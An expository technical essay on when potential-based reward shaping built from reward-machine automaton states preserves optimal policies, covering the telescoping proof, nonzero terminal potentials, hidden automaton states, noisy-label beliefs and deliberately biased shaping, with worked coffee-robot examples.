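# Where policy invariance of automaton-based reward shaping breaks: episodic, discounted and average-reward tasks

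## Shaping rewards from automaton states and the guarantee they carry

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. In automaton-based reward shaping, a designer writes the task as a logical formula or a small finite-state machine, tracks the learner's progress through it, and adds extra reward for that progress. This helps most when the base reward (the original task's reward, before shaping) arrives only at the end of a long task.

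Extra reward can also draw an agent away from its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back now earns a net 1 point, so the bicycle can score more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported the same behaviour in 1998 in a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

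Potential-based shaping is the standard remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state, and at every step adds to the base reward

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor defined below. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy. The property goes by the name of policy invariance: the shaped task and the base task have the same optimal policies under the same objective. The proof rests on a few assumptions that automaton-based methods do not always meet, so it is worth seeing exactly where each one enters.

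### Decision processes, returns and Q-functions

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

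The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step contributes 0.9³ = 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows the optimal policy's Q-function, Q\*, can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q\*(s, a) in each state. Q-learning, the algorithm behind most of the work discussed here, estimates Q\* by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′) after each step, where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Using an estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

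### From a formula to a reward machine

The running example comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). A robot on an office floor must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The episode ends with a base reward of 1 if the robot delivers the coffee, or 0 if it breaks a decoration.

Linear temporal logic is a language for statements of this kind. It adds to ordinary logic operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). LTL formulas apply to infinite runs, and LTLf formulas, in the same syntax, to finite ones. With c for coffee, o for the office and d for a decoration, the core of the task is

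□¬d ∧ ◇(c ∧ ◇o),

or: never a decoration, and at some point coffee, and at that point or later the office.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, turn such a formula into a reward function. They first use an existing tool to compile it into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one set of event labels per step and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. (For LTLf, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, though they point to tools that do well in practice.) They then attach a reward to every transition into an accepting state, which marks the formula as satisfied. The result is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads event labels and outputs the reward for each step. Several formulas with separate rewards combine into one machine whose states are tuples of the automata's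 states.

One detail matters for the coffee task. Once a run has satisfied the formula above, every careful continuation satisfies it too, so the construction would go on rewarding the robot at each step after delivery. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the formula to rule this out. Toro Icarte and colleagues get the same effect with terminal states, in which the task itself ends. Their machine has four states:

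- u0, the start, before the robot has coffee;
- u1, after it has picked up coffee;
- a good terminal state, which the machine enters from u1 at the office, with base reward 1;
- a bad terminal state, which it enters from u0 or u1 at a decoration, with base reward 0.

The same step into the office earns 1 in u1 and nothing in u0, so the reward is not Markovian in the environment state alone. It is Markovian in the product state, which pairs the environment state with the automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the task is an ordinary Markov decision process over these pairs, so a standard algorithm can run on it unchanged.

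A corridor of three cells shows how much a policy can gain from knowing the automaton state. Suppose the coffee is in the left cell, the office is in the right cell and the robot starts in the middle. A policy on product states goes left in u0 and right in u1, and delivers on the third step, so with γ = 0.9 its return is γ² = 0.81. A deterministic policy on cells alone must always pick the same direction in the middle cell. Its return is 0, because the robot never reaches the office if it picks left and never gets coffee if it picks right. A policy that goes left from the middle cell with probability p has an expected return of γ²p(1 − p) / [(1 − γ²p)(1 − γ²(1 − p))], which is largest at p = ½, where it is about 0.57.

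### Two ways to choose the potential

In automaton-based shaping, Φ depends on the automaton part of the product state. The simplest choice uses distance to acceptance, which is the fewest transitions from an automaton state to an accepting one, and gives closer states a higher potential. Camacho and colleagues had used this in earlier work on planning with LTL rewards. In the coffee machine, u1 is one transition from acceptance and u0 is two, so Φ(u1) = −1 and Φ(u0) = −2, with 0 at the good terminal state. The bad terminal state has no path to acceptance, so its distance is infinite and the designer has to choose a finite value by hand.

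Their 2019 paper introduces a second construction, which uses the reward machine's rewards as well as its structure. It treats the machine as a small decision process in which the learner may choose any event at every step, and computes the value v of each machine state by value iteration. This starts from v = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces v(u) with the largest available sum of the reward and γ times the value of the next machine state, until the values stop changing. For the coffee machine at γ = 0.9, this gives v(u1) = 1 and v(u0) = 0.9, with 0 at both terminal states. The potential is Φ = −v.

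The minus sign is surprising because Φ = V\*, the true optimal value with a plus sign, would make the optimal value of the shaped task zero everywhere and the learning problem easy. Klassen points this out and takes it as a hint to approximate V\*. The table gives the shaping reward F on each transition of the coffee machine under three potentials, all of which are 0 at both terminal states.

| Transition | Φ = −v | Φ = +v | Φ = −distance |
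|---|---|---|---|
| stay in u0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.2 |
| u0 to u1 (coffee) | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| u0 to bad terminal | 0.9 | −0.9 | 2 |
| stay in u1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| u1 to good terminal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| u1 to bad terminal | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Under Φ = −v, the robot earns nothing for picking up the coffee, 0.09 for each step it dawdles without it, and 0.9 for smashing a decoration. Camacho and colleagues noticed the reward for smashing a decoration, and answer that the robot gets it only once and then forfeits all other reward, while the reward for delivery has risen from 1 to 2. That is true but doesn't show that the optimal policy is safe, which the telescoping argument does.

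### Why the best action does not change

Write s for a product state, and let a run pass through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first N steps the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away again. Every potential between the two ends cancels, and the sum is

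γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first of these two pieces is the end term. If |Φ| never exceeds some bound B, the end term is at most γ^N B in size, and for γ < 1 this shrinks to zero as N grows. Over an infinite run, then,

shaped return = base return − Φ(s₀).

This holds run by run, whatever the learner does and however chance falls out. Taking the average over all runs that start in s with action a gives

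Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

with Q′ for the Q-function of the shaped task. The subtracted amount does not depend on a. All actions in a state move up or down together, the largest stays the largest, and the optimal policies of the two tasks coincide. Since the identity holds for every policy and not only for the optimal one, a policy that falls short of the optimum by some amount in the base task falls short by the same amount in the shaped one.

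The coffee task allows a direct check with Φ = −v and γ = 0.9. An ended episode counts here as an infinite run that stays in its terminal state with reward 0 and potential 0.

| Run | Shaped rewards | Base return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee on step 2, delivery on step 4 | 0.09, 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| decoration on step 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| coffee on step 2, decoration on step 3 | 0.09, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
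| wandering for ever without coffee | 0.09, 0.09, … | 0 | 0.9 |

Each shaped return exceeds its base return by exactly 0.9, which is −Φ(u0). The robot that smashes a decoration on the first step receives the same total as the robot that wanders forever, but receives it all at once rather than gradually. The robot that delivers still receives 0.729 more than either.

Klassen derives the same identity another way in his slides on the 1999 paper. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of the unknown function. For bounded rewards and γ < 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

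In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, given the same experience, a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). If the action rule depends only on differences between Q-values, as greedy selection does, the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities.

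This may explain the odd minus sign. In their gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started all Q-values at 2, far above any attainable value. On the coffee task, shaping with Φ = −v is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u0 and 1.0 in u1, close to the ceilings of 0.9 and 1. This removes much of the optimism that the learner would otherwise have to unlearn. Shaping sped up Q-learning in their gridworlds but did not help in their continuous domains, where neural networks replaced the table.

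The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, includes ablation experiments with a potential computed from shortest paths in the automaton. One algorithm converged to a suboptimal policy, and another collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

### The conditions, and the converse

Each assumption does its work at a particular line of the derivation.

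Φ has to be a fixed function of the product state, because the Φ(s₁) that the learner receives on arrival must cancel the Φ(s₁) that it gives back on departure. If a designer revises Φ in between, the difference remains. A common way to make this mistake is to fade the shaping out during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping signals that change over time, notes that multiplying F by a weight w_k that changes with the step k does not preserve invariance. Collecting the terms in Φ(s_k) leaves γ^k(w_(k−1) − w_k)Φ(s_k) at step k. Putting the weight inside the potential fixes this, because the added reward becomes γw_(k+1)Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s), which telescopes again.

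Φ must also be bounded, or the end term may not vanish. An automaton has finitely many states, so a potential on them is bounded if every value is finite. The only exception here is the bad terminal state, whose infinite distance can make its potential infinite.

The γ in F has to be the discount factor in the learner's return. Otherwise, the two Φ(s₁) terms no longer cancel, and a residue remains at every step.

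The end term, γ^N Φ(s_N), must also vanish. Over infinite discounted runs, it goes to zero without further conditions on the end state. When an episode stops after N steps, the term stays in the return unless the potential of the final state is zero, which is why both terminal states in the coffee example have potential 0. If the objective is average reward per step, there is no shrinking factor γ^N, so a different argument is needed. Ng and colleagues did cover one undiscounted case, γ = 1, under conditions that Klassen lists: every policy must reach an absorbing end state with probability 1, no reward may follow there, and, for the identity above to hold, Φ must be 0 in that state.

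The 1999 paper also contains a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces in full. If F is not potential-based, meaning that no Φ produces it, then there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the base task. People often read too much into this result, which establishes that some such task exists but not that F leads to suboptimal policies in the task at hand. Ng and colleagues include the same caveat in their abstract, writing that other transformations may give suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process.

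A bonus of 1 for delivering the coffee shows that a shaping reward can preserve the optimal policies of a particular task without being potential-based. No potential produces this bonus, because the zeros on the waiting steps force Φ = 0 in u0, u1 and the terminal states, which would make F on delivery 0 too. Yet in the coffee task the bonus doubles the base reward, which doubles every return and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If a delivery instead has a base reward of −0.5, the best policy in the base task never delivers. Adding the bonus raises the reward for a delivery to +0.5, and every optimal policy then delivers whenever it can. So only a potential-based F is safe without any knowledge of the task, but a designer who knows something about the task has more options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises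 all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### When the learner sees only the environment state

The corridor example showed that a learner that cannot see the automaton state may be unable to maximize a base reward from a reward machine. When the base reward depends only on the environment state, such a learner would do perfectly well without shaping, but adding automaton-based shaping can make it fail.

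The telescoped sum itself survives. For a given starting state, every policy's return still shifts by −Φ(s₀), since that is true run by run. What breaks is the one-step update. A Q-learner that sees only the environment state e stores one value for e and averages over the automaton states in which it has visited e. Call the average potential over those visits Φ̄(e). If the identity were to carry over, the learned values would have to be Q(e, a) − Φ̄(e). Put that into the shaped Bellman equation, with u′ and e′ for the next automaton and environment states, and a term is left over on the right-hand side:

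γ · E[Φ(u′) − Φ̄(e′)], given e and a.

On the product state, Φ̄(e′) equals Φ(u′), so the term is zero. Without the automaton state, the term depends on the action and can change which action ranks highest.

In this example, the potentials are Φ(u0) = −0.9 and Φ(u1) = −1, and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. The robot starts in a hallway without coffee and can walk to room Y, picking up coffee on the way, or to room Z without coffee. The next step ends the episode with a base reward of 1 in Y and 0.98 in Z, whether or not the robot has coffee. The base Q-values in the hallway are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Y and 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 for Z, so Y is better. Half of all visits to Y come from other episodes, which start there without coffee.

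With the product state, the shaped Q-values are 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8 for Y and 0.09 + 0.9 × (0.98 + 0.9) = 1.782 for Z. Both have risen by 0.9, as they should. Without the automaton state, the learner averages the last shaping reward in Y over visits with coffee (1) and without (0.9), and gets 0.95. Its value for going to Y is 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.755, which is below the 1.782 for Z. The leftover term is 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95) = −0.045, more than twice the size of Y's original lead of 0.018.

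Sometimes the automaton state is unknown because the sensors that detect events are unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces the state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state, and defines the belief's potential as the expected potential under it. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to holding coffee and 0.3 to being in u0, the potential is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.97. The potential is still a fixed function, now of the belief, and the derivation holds as long as the learner's state includes the belief.

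Bahrpeyma likewise observes that a potential on automaton states is a fixed function whose input changes during an episode, and that the guarantee is the 1999 theorem applied to a larger state space. He adds that the guarantee applies to the potential built from the automaton, not to reward machines as such. A reward machine is a way of writing down a reward function, and shaping is one of several uses for it.

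Another is to split the task at the machine's transitions and learn a separate policy for each piece, which can produce a suboptimal overall policy even without shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that their hierarchical method sends the robot to the nearest coffee machine even when going to a farther one would make the whole trip shorter, because the policy for fetching coffee is trained to finish its own piece as quickly as possible.

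## Nonzero potentials at accepting and terminal states

In the coffee task, the 0.9 the robot gets for breaking a decoration does no harm because both terminal states have potential 0. Many automaton-based potentials, however, are nonzero where an episode ends. Grześ (2017) analyzed this case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* for any run that stops after N steps.

Since the agent takes no action in the final state s_N, the telescoping sum from the previous section stops after N shaping rewards, and its end term stays in the return:

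shaped return = base return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions do not affect Φ(s₀), but they do affect the end term, γ^N Φ(s_N), because they determine the final state s_N and the number of steps N. The identity also holds at γ = 1, where γ^N = 1 and the end term depends only on the final state.

### A wrong goal, and a fix that moves the error

Grześ's example has a state with potential 0 and two actions, each of which ends the episode. One leads to goal g₁, with base reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other leads to goal g₂, with base reward 100 and potential 10. The agent should choose g₂. With shaping, g₁ is worth 1000γ and g₂ is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁ when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

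In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed to fix this by paying no shaping reward on the last transition. He withdrew the proposal in 2017 because the same differences in potential can occur one state earlier. If shaping stops after N − 1 steps, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) − Φ(s₀), which still depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

We can move the potentials from the goals to a waiting room in front of each one, 1000 before g₁ and 10 before g₂. With no shaping on the last step, the route to g₁ now earns 1000γ, and the route to g₂ earns 10γ + 100γ = 110γ. This makes the example worse, because the agent now prefers g₁ at every positive γ. Shaping the last step as usual, with potential 0 at the goals, restores the base returns, since the route to g₁ then earns 1000γ + γ(0 − 1000) = 0 and the route to g₂ earns 10γ + γ(100 − 10) = 100γ.

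The earlier fix also ruins the coffee task. Take the potentials Φ(u0) = −0.9 and Φ(u1) = −1 from before, with γ = 0.9, and drop the shaping reward on the last step. A robot that delivers on step N starts from u0 and ends from u1, so its shaped return is

γ^(N−1) × 1 + γ^(N−1) × (−1) + 0.9 = 0.9.

The base reward and the leftover potential cancel exactly, so delivering on step 4, delivering on step 400 and wandering forever without coffee are all worth 0.9, which gives the robot no reason to deliver.

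The slides for Grześ's conference talk compare three conditions. His thesis required F = 0 on the step into the goal, Ng and colleagues required F = 0 on steps out of the goal, and the proof requires Φ = 0 at the goal. The second condition can hold while the third fails. For example, at γ = 1, an agent that stays in a goal with potential 1000 receives a shaping reward of 1000 − 1000 = 0, but the shaping reward for entering the goal already included the 1000.

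With several agents, the end term can create a new equilibrium. Grześ uses a two-step game in which both players receive 10 if their actions match, −10 if they mismatch, and 9 if the first player opts out at the start. A mismatch is not a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), because the first player would rather opt out. If the mismatch outcome has potential M and every other state has potential 0, then at γ = 1 any M above 20 makes the mismatch the best outcome for both players, and therefore an equilibrium.

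### Why potentials that peak at acceptance cause trouble

A designer who wants to reward progress will naturally give the accepting state the highest potential. For the coffee machine, setting each state's potential to the number of machine states minus the distance to acceptance gives Φ(u0) = 2, Φ(u1) = 3 and 4 at the good terminal state. At γ = 0.9, the delivery step earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, which looks right.

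Setting the terminal potential to 0 turns this into 0 − 3 = −3. With the base reward of 1, the robot receives −2 when it completes the task. The guarantee still holds because the −3 cancels the potential of 3 reached in earlier steps, but the negative reward looks like a bug in a log. A designer who tries to fix it by restoring the terminal potential of 4 also brings back the end term. A better repair is to subtract 4 from the potentials of u0, u1 and the good terminal state, which gives −2, −1 and 0. The delivery step then earns a shaping reward of +1, and no end term is left as long as the bad terminal state also has potential 0.

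Leaving the 4 in place often does no damage, which probably helps the mistake to survive. Suppose that success always has a base reward of 1, nothing else has any reward, and every other ending has potential 0. A delivery on step N then has a shaped return of

γ^(N−1) + 4γ^N − 2 = 4.6γ^(N−1) − 2.

This is a fixed multiple of the base return minus a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Many test tasks have this form.

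The ranking changes once deliveries differ in value. Suppose the robot can bring ordinary coffee on step 2 for a base reward of 1, or walk to a better machine and deliver on step 4 for a base reward of 1.3. The base returns are 0.9 and 0.948, so the better coffee is the optimal choice without shaping. The end terms are 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and 0.656 × 4 = 2.62, and the shaped returns are 2.14 for the ordinary coffee and 1.57 for the better one. Both runs end in the same accepting state with the same potential, but the end term shrinks with N, so a difference of two steps is enough to change the optimal policy.

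### Equal potentials are not enough

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem in their method. Their value iteration never updates the terminal states, so these states keep their initial value of 0 and therefore have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, every shaped return measured from u1 is then exactly 1 higher than its base return. Wandering forever and breaking a decoration both have a shaped return of 1.0, and delivering immediately has a shaped return of 2.0.

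Their explanation of the zeros is less accurate. They regret having to reward the robot for reaching a bad terminal state. They write that they cannot give good and bad terminal states different potentials because potential-based shaping assumes that all terminal states have the same value. That assumption would allow any common value, including 1, not only zero.

To test this on the coffee task, let γ = 0.9 and Φ(u0) = 0, and let both terminal states have potential c. The potential of u1 cancels. The table lists the shaped returns for three values of c. The column for c = 0 also gives the base returns, since Φ(u0) = 0.

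| Run | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks a decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.900 | −1.800 |
| delivers on step 5 | 0.656 | 1.247 | −0.525 |
| delivers on step 10 | 0.387 | 0.736 | −0.310 |
| wanders for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 1, a robot that needs 10 steps to deliver gets a higher return by breaking a decoration immediately. Breaking a decoration on the first step is worth 0.9, and a delivery on step N is worth 1.9 × 0.9^(N−1), which is 0.909 for N = 8 and 0.818 for N = 9. So if a decoration is one step away, the robot delivers when the trip takes at most 8 steps and otherwise breaks the decoration. With c = −2, the robot never delivers, because it gets a higher return by never ending the episode.

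A little algebra explains both columns. Write Φ as (Φ − c) + c. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ(Φ(s′) − c) − (Φ(s) − c)] − (1 − γ)c.

The bracket is a shaping reward whose potential is 0 at every terminal state, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The remaining term subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward on every step until the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, a common terminal potential of 1 therefore gives the robot a penalty of 0.1 per step, and a common potential of −2 gives it a reward of 0.2 per step.

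At γ = 1, the charge is zero, and giving all goals the same potential can be enough to preserve the optimal policy. Grześ derives this case from a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. For every state other than the start and the goals, expected arrivals equal expected departures, so their potentials drop out of the total. Shaping then adds the sum, over all goals, of the goal's potential times the probability of ending there. (The printed derivation leaves out −Φ(s₀), which is constant and does not affect the choice of policy.) The probabilities add up to 1, so if all goals have potential C, every policy gains C. In the coffee task with γ = 1 and C = 1, breaking a decoration is worth 1 and delivering is worth 2 at any step, each one more than in the base task.

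Every policy must also reach a terminal state for the argument to hold. A robot that can stay in u0 forever never receives C. With C = −2 and γ = 1, it gets 0 for wandering and 1 − 2 = −1 for delivering, so the optimal policy is to wander.

For γ < 1, a common potential C is harmless if every episode lasts exactly N steps, since γ^N C is then a constant. An automaton task that ends on success does not meet this condition. Toro Icarte and colleagues probably carried over a rule for undiscounted tasks, but they set their own potentials to 0, so the slip does not affect their experiments.

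### Carrying on after the end

The infinite-run proof in the previous section required only that the potentials of terminal states be finite. This does not conflict with Grześ, because the process in the infinite-run proof never stops. Its terminal states are absorbing, so an agent that enters one never leaves and keeps receiving the shaping reward.

In an absorbing state with potential c, each further step pays γc − c = −(1 − γ)c. Starting from step N, these payments have a discounted sum of

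−(1 − γ)c × (γ^N + γ^(N+1) + …) = −γ^N c,

which is the end term with its sign reversed. In Grześ's two-goal example at γ = 0.9, an agent in g₁ would have to pay 100 on every later step, for a discounted total of 900, and its score would drop from 900 to 0. An agent in g₂ would pay 1 per step, or 9 in total, and go from 109 to 100. The two goals have different potentials and the ranking is still correct.

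Actual learning code ends the episode at a terminal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues, for example, describe the product of environment and machine as a decision process with absorbing terminal states, but their last Q-learning update uses the reward alone, which amounts to assigning the terminal state a value of 0. In the shaped task, however, every value should be lower than its base value by Φ(s), so a terminal state with potential c should have the value −c. One can insert this value by hand, which makes the final update use r + γc − Φ(s) + γ(−c) = r − Φ(s). Setting the terminal potential to 0 gives the same result more simply.

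### Accepting states that a run can leave

In the coffee task, the accepting state is terminal as well, and it is easy to treat the two as one idea. In LTLf they come apart. Consider the formula

□(c → ◇o),

which requires that whenever the robot picks up coffee, it visits the office at that point or later. Its automaton has two states. In q0, no coffee is outstanding, and q0 is accepting. Picking up coffee away from the office leads to q1, which is not accepting, and visiting the office leads back. A run starts in an accepting state and may leave it and return to it many times. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on the state it is in when it stops.

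Requiring accepting states to have potential 0 is therefore unnecessary in the middle of a run, where any finite value is fine, and does nothing for runs that end in q1.

For example, suppose the robot ends an episode by driving to its dock. The base reward is 1 for docking with no coffee outstanding and 0.9 for docking with a coffee still on board. The robot is in q1, one step from the dock, and needs three steps to deliver the coffee and then dock. At γ = 0.9, docking now is worth 0.9 and delivering first is worth 0.81, so docking now is optimal. The distance potential sets Φ(q0) = 0 and Φ(q1) = −1. With this shaping, docking now earns 0.9 plus a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Delivering first earns 0.81 plus a total discounted shaping reward of 1, for a total of 1.81. Shaping therefore makes delivering first optimal, even though the accepting state has potential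 0.

If the potential is 0 on arrival at the dock, whatever the automaton state, docking now earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, against 1.81 for delivering first, and the order is right again. Grześ puts the rule in this form. The zero belongs to the state in which a particular trajectory stops, and if another trajectory passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its usual potential there. In code, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on ordinary steps and −Φ(s) on the step that ends the episode. (Episodes that a time limit cuts off need more care, and a task that restarts after acceptance may have no last state at all.)

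### Potentials on beliefs

The distinction matters in practice for the noisy-sensor methods. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) have a robot learn the reward machine itself from unreliable event detectors. Since the robot cannot be sure of its machine state, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. At each step, it takes every pair of a machine state and a possible set of events, looks up which state the machine would move to, and adds the pair's probability to that state's total.

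Even an accurate sensor leaves a lot of doubt about rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the 2026 extension of this work, gives an example with two coffee machines on a grid of 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is there. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only about 0.65, because the many empty cells produce about one false alarm for every two true detections. A robot that was nearly certain of being in u0 now assigns probability 0.65 to u1 and 0.35 to u0.

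A belief's potential is the expected potential of the machine states. Both papers define a machine state's potential as the number of states minus the distance to acceptance, so it is highest at acceptance. In their coffee task, the machine has four states and can go straight from u0 to acceptance if the coffee and office events occur together. Both u0 and u1 are therefore one transition from acceptance and have potential 3. The accepting state has potential 4, and the rejecting state has potential −∞ because no path leads from it to acceptance. At γ = 0.9, picking up coffee gives the same shaping reward as standing still, 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3.

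In the worked example in both papers, the belief moves from certainty in u0 to an equal split between u1 and the accepting state. The shaping reward is 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15. The accepting state contributes its full potential of 4, and the definition of the shaping reward makes no exception for the last step of an episode. Both papers state that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies, but the shaping they define does so only if the code sets the final potential to 0.

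The accepting state's potential alone would do little harm because, as explained above, success has a single base reward of 1. The rejecting state is a bigger problem because the 2026 paper replaces its infinite distance with "a sufficiently large number" in practice, and that number enters the end term. Consider an example with that paper's base rewards, 1 for success and −1 for a dead end, in which labels are known with certainty. A shortcut delivers on step 2 with probability 0.95 and breaks a decoration on step 2 with probability 0.05. A safe route always delivers on step 4. At γ = 0.9, the base returns are 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.81 for the shortcut and 0.729 for the safe route, so the shortcut is better. If the rejecting state has potential −100, the end terms are 0.81 × (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100) = −0.97 for the shortcut and 0.656 × 4 = 2.62 for the safe route. The safe route now wins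 by a wide margin, and it wins for any rejecting potential below −13.2. A designer might well prefer the safe route, but the base reward does not include that preference.

When the robot has only a belief about the machine state, the whole final belief must have potential 0. In the 2024 algorithm, an episode ends when the environment signals completion, when the most likely machine state is accepting or rejecting, or after a fixed number of steps, so the final belief can still be uncertain. If it assigns 0.6 to acceptance and 0.4 to u1, its potential is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. Setting the potentials of the accepting and rejecting states to 0 would still leave 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the robot's return would depend on how certain its final belief was. With a rejecting potential of −100, a remaining 1% belief that a decoration is broken lowers the final potential by about 1. Setting the final belief's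 potential to 0 is easy, since both papers assume that the robot knows for certain when an episode has ended.

Parać and colleagues compared training with and without shaping. Robots trained without it needed substantially more episodes and were less proficient at the end of training, and the gap widened as noise increased. This is good evidence that the shaping is useful on their tasks, but it does not test invariance. That would require a task where the shaped and base optima could differ, such as the one with the shortcut.

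### Keeping the end term on purpose

Sometimes a nonzero potential at the end is the reason to use shaping. Grześ describes such a case in R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-max assumes that any action it has not yet tried often enough leads to an imaginary state of maximal value, so its plans stop where the learned model ends. If the potential is 0 there, shaping does not change the plans, and even a very informative potential has no effect on exploration. Grześ proves that R-max remains optimistic as long as unknown states have non-negative potentials. Those potentials can then rank the unexplored states by how promising they are, while true terminal states, once known, have potential 0.

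In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument for ordinary learners. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as one with rooms instead of grid cells, and use its optimal values as the potential in the full task. The full task has a base reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the goal or after a fixed number of steps.

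If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), so the learner can't tell from its returns whether it is getting closer. This fits Wiewiora's result from the previous section that such shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values, which later updates gradually overwrite. If the final state keeps its potential, an episode that runs out of time in the room next to the goal scores higher than one that ends far away, however long the learner trains. Cipollone and colleagues call this a persistent exploration bias. They accept that it may change the optimal policy, and call the shaped task the "biased" one.

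The bias is mild when outcomes are certain. In their tasks the goal itself has a value of 0, and no other state has a value above 1. An episode that reaches the goal on step N scores γ^(N−1), which is more than an episode that stops elsewhere at the time limit T can score, since that is at most γ^T. When outcomes are random, the order can reverse. Suppose a robot stands next to the goal, in a room with value 1 in the simplified model, and its only way in succeeds half the time and otherwise drops it into a pit with potential 0. In the base task, trying is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0. With five steps left and γ = 0.9, waiting outside until time runs out is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 in the biased task, so the optimal choice there is to wait.

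To recover an unbiased policy, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same transitions. The first uses the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The second uses the base rewards, and its policy is the algorithm's output. They prove that this policy converges to the optimum. The proof relies on the fact that an off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose, provided the other policy always gives every action some probability. The biased task has the same states and actions as the base task, so a policy that explores one explores the other. The end term therefore affects which experience the second learner gets, but not what it converges to. The method requires training a second set of estimates, and algorithms that learn only from their own policy's actions cannot use it.

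They also bound the loss from following the biased optimum in the base task, by

2|S̄|(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²,

where |S̄| is the number of abstract states, ε measures how differently the biased and true optimal policies move between those regions, and ν measures how unevenly valuable the entry points of a region are. The bound is very loose. With eight regions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0, it comes to 16, in a task where no policy can lose more than 1. The convergence of the second learner does not depend on it.

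In their experiments, Q-learning on a map with eight rooms did noticeably better with the biased shaping than with the zero-potential version. Early in training, only the biased returns varied with how close an episode had come to the goal. When they added impossible shortcuts to the simplified model, learning slowed but still converged to the desired policy.

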